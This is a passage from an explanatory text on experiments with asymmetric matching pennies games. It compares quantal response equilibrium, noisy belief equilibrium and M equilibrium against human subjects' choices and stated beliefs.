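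Noisy belief equilibrium still overstates the own-payoff effect. It predicts that row players choose Up 75 per cent of the time in all three X = 9 games, but they did so between 59 and 64 per cent of the time. Adding risk aversion improves the fit of both noisy belief equilibrium and QRE and narrows the gap between them, though Friedman still finds that noisy belief equilibrium fits better. In Selten and Chmura's twelve games, QRE fits more of the games better when each is estimated separately, while noisy belief equilibrium fits better when one parameter is used for all of them. The separate estimates of τ range from 0.36 to 1.67, so the noisiness of beliefs, like λ, is not a fixed trait of people.

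The theories also differ in games where one action is worse whatever the opponent does, though matching pennies is not such a game. Players with noisy beliefs never choose the worse action, so none of them would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Because real people sometimes do, Friedman adds a small chance of a random choice for games of this kind.

### Asking players what they expect

Friedman and Ward recruited 164 undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard. Each subject kept one role and played six asymmetric matching pennies games, mixed in with a few other games. The payoffs were chances of winning $10. X was 4, 2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, where one point is a 20 per cent chance.

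In the first stage, subjects played each game twice against randomly drawn opponents. In the second, 110 of them played each game five more times. Each time, they stated the probability that a randomly chosen opponent had picked Left (or Up) in the first stage, then chose an action to play against a recorded first-stage choice. The other 54 played the second stage without stating beliefs. Nobody learned any results until the end, so a subject whose answer changed from 30 to 55 per cent had received no new information in between.

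The payment rule rewarded honest answers. For each belief that counted, the computer drew a number from 0 to 100. When the stated belief was above that number, the subject won $5 if the opponent had chosen the action. Otherwise the subject had a percent chance of winning $5 equal to the number drawn. Misstating a belief could only lower the chance of winning, whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

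The table gives first-stage choices for all subjects and the median beliefs of those who stated them. The last column gives the row players' choices after they had stated a belief.

| X | Observed p | Column players' belief about p | Observed q | Row players' belief about q | p after stating beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
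| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Row players guessed the column players' frequencies well. Column players expected row players to go for the larger prize far more often than they actually did, and in all six games the data reject the hypothesis that column players' beliefs were unbiased.

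This mistake explains choices that QRE cannot. At X = 2, row players chose Up 42 per cent of the time, so Left was worth 0.58 points to a column player and Right 0.42, but column players chose Right three times in four. A player with correct beliefs and noisy choices would have chosen Left more often than Right, but someone who expects row players to choose Up 69 per cent of the time has good reason to choose Right. Friedman and Ward find that this game's result lies significantly outside the range that either QRE or noisy belief equilibrium permits.

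Friedman and Ward show that careless reporting is unlikely to explain why so many column players reported beliefs that were too high. If their true beliefs were unbiased, half of them would be above the real frequency. Even if all of those subjects reported too high a number, and half of the others did so by chance, at most three quarters of the reports could be too high. At X = 4 the share was much greater.

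The data are consistent with the other axioms. Beliefs move in the right direction from game to game, and subjects choose an action more often when their stated belief makes it more attractive. They also choose the better reply more often than the worse one. Row players seemed to violate this last condition, and Friedman and Ward counted it as a failure in the 2019 version of the paper. At X = 4, for example, Up is the better reply once Left is more likely than 20 per cent, but row players favoured Up only when they put Left above about 35 per cent.

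The 2024 version attributes this to row players valuing a prize of 4 at less than four times a prize of 1, even though the prizes were lottery tickets. Nearly all the violations disappear after adjusting for this, but the support is limited because Friedman and Ward estimated the adjustment from the same choices it explains.

### How much of the noise is in beliefs

Individual subjects' stated beliefs varied widely. Over five statements about the same game, the gap between a subject's highest and lowest answers averaged 25 percentage points for row players and 21 for column players. Removing each subject's trend lowers these figures only to 21 and 18.

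The variation in stated beliefs predicted choices, so it was not just careless typing. When a column player raised their stated chance of Up by one percentage point, their probability of choosing Left fell by 0.4 to 1 point. This held even for beliefs at least 30 points from one half, where a small change doesn't alter the best response. Players who always chose the better reply would respond only when a belief crossed one half, so choices must be noisy too.

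Friedman and Ward compared the two kinds of noise by predicting each subject's choice frequencies in two ways. The first removes the noise in beliefs by replacing a subject's five stated beliefs with their median, and keeps a noisy choice rule fitted to that subject. The second removes the noise in choices by assuming that the subject always plays the best reply to each stated belief. The table shows how far the predictions were from the observed frequencies on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

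| | Noisy choices only | Noisy beliefs only | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row players | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Column players | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Four column players who almost always chose the worse reply account for the difference in the second row. Without them, noisy beliefs do slightly better (0.09 against 0.10). Friedman and Ward conclude that the two kinds of noise matter equally, and the latest version of their paper (2025) keeps that conclusion.

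The equal split concerns how well each kind of noise predicts individual subjects. It does not show how much each contributes to the gap between group play and Nash equilibrium, because both calculations keep a subject's typical belief even when it is wrong. The 2019 version came closer to testing QRE because its calculation without belief noise assumed that every subject had correct beliefs. Noisy choices with correct beliefs predicted row players better than exact replies to stated beliefs did, and the reverse was true for column players. This fits the table of beliefs, in which column players were the ones who misjudged their opponents.

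Friedman and Ward think that the large payoff stands out and draws both players' attention to the row player. In their account, column players expect the row player to go for it and reason no further, while row players also consider how the column player will react. Consistent with this, row players took longer over every game. All subjects also played two other games in both roles, in which one player has an action that is better whatever the opponent does. Subjects from the row role put a 56 per cent chance on an opponent expecting them to take that action, compared with 33 per cent for subjects from the column role. Since the experimenters assigned roles at random, experience in the role probably caused the difference.

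If a model treats noise in beliefs as noise in choices, its predictions can be badly wrong in a new setting. Friedman and Ward imagine a game with X = 4 in which row players choose Up 60 per cent of the time and column players choose Right 60 per cent of the time. Up is then worth 1.6 points on average and Down 0.6. If QRE fits these choices exactly, it also predicts that row players would take a certain 1.6 over a certain 0.6 only 60 per cent of the time. Most people would surely take the larger amount almost always, because they would not have to guess what anyone else will do.

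At X = 4, a model with noise in both choices and beliefs permits 51 per cent of all possible outcomes, compared with 15 per cent for a model with either kind of noise alone. The combined model is therefore hard to reject using choices alone, but the column players' beliefs contradict it.

### A set of beliefs instead of a single point

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2017) object to the equilibrium part of QRE, and quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." They argue that people who make mistakes are unlikely to know one another's exact frequencies, which even a perfect reasoner could calculate only with a numerical approximation. The objection is weaker once people have played enough rounds to learn the frequencies.

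M equilibrium replaces the assumption that beliefs are exactly correct with two conditions on rankings. First, players choose an action more often if it has a higher expected payoff under their own beliefs. Second, those beliefs can be wrong, but they must rank a player's actions by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual choices do. An M equilibrium is the largest set of choices and beliefs that meets both conditions, and the model has no parameter to estimate.

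In asymmetric matching pennies with X above 1, the two conditions give the following ranges:

| | Frequency of Up | Frequency of Left |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 1/2 to 1 | 1/(X + 1) to 1/2 |
| Opponent's belief | 1/2 to 1 | 1/(X + 1) to 1 |

The permitted choices form the same rectangle as in regular QRE, but the range of permitted beliefs is much wider. At X = 4, a row player may expect Left with any probability above 20 per cent, because all those beliefs make Up the better reply. Different players may also hold different beliefs.

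Goeree and Louis tested the idea with five asymmetric matching pennies games. Nash equilibrium, several versions of QRE and level-k models each give the same predictions for all five. An experimenter can keep such predictions fixed by adding constants to payoffs, as Selten and Chmura did in their paired games.

Choice frequencies and stated beliefs both differed substantially and significantly across the five games. Beliefs did not match opponents' choices in any game, and subjects disagreed with one another. A model that predicts the same pair (p, q) for all five games cannot explain the differences across games, whatever its parameter value. A model in which everyone knows the true frequencies cannot explain the mismatch or the disagreement. Noisy belief equilibrium allows people to disagree, but it predicts the same frequencies in all five games if the noise stays the same, because its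 prediction depends on payoffs only through the Nash equilibrium.

Selten and Chmura's paired games suggest the same thing, because play differed within some pairs, most of all between Games 1 and 7.

Goeree and Louis report that the results accord well with M equilibrium, but the theory permits so many beliefs that data fit it more easily than they would fit a point prediction. It also lacks some of QRE's predictions. It allows the same range of frequencies for Up at X = 4 and X = 9, so it does not predict that Up becomes more common as the prize grows between the two. Data can still contradict it, as they did at X = 2 in Friedman and Ward's experiment, where the column players' typical belief made Right the better reply while the row players' actual choices made Left better.

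### Does asking for beliefs change play?

Once Friedman and Ward's row players had to state beliefs, they chose Up 12 percentage points less often at X = 4 than they had in the first stage, and 19 points more often at X = 0.25. The own-payoff effect reversed, with Up more common at X = 0.5 than at X = 4. Subjects who never stated beliefs played similarly in both stages, so asking for beliefs must have caused the change. Friedman and Ward's best guess is that it made row players think harder about what column players would do.

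Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found a similar effect in repeated asymmetric matching pennies. Asking players to state their beliefs changed play, but only for the player whose two actions had very unequal prizes. Beliefs inferred from opponents' past choices could also predict a player's actions better than the player's stated beliefs.

Stated beliefs predict choices imperfectly in other games too. In Friedman and Ward's data, row players chose the best reply to their own stated belief 64 per cent of the time and column players 85 per cent. Wolff and Folli (2024) observe that best-reply rates in the literature vary widely between studies and are far too low to be explained by ordinary slips of 5 to 10 per cent.

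These problems weaken the evidence about row players most. Their stated beliefs may not be the ones behind their first-stage choices, so asking for beliefs may have partly produced the close match between those beliefs and the column players' behaviour. The evidence that column players held exaggerated beliefs is stronger, because asking for their beliefs changed their choices only a little.
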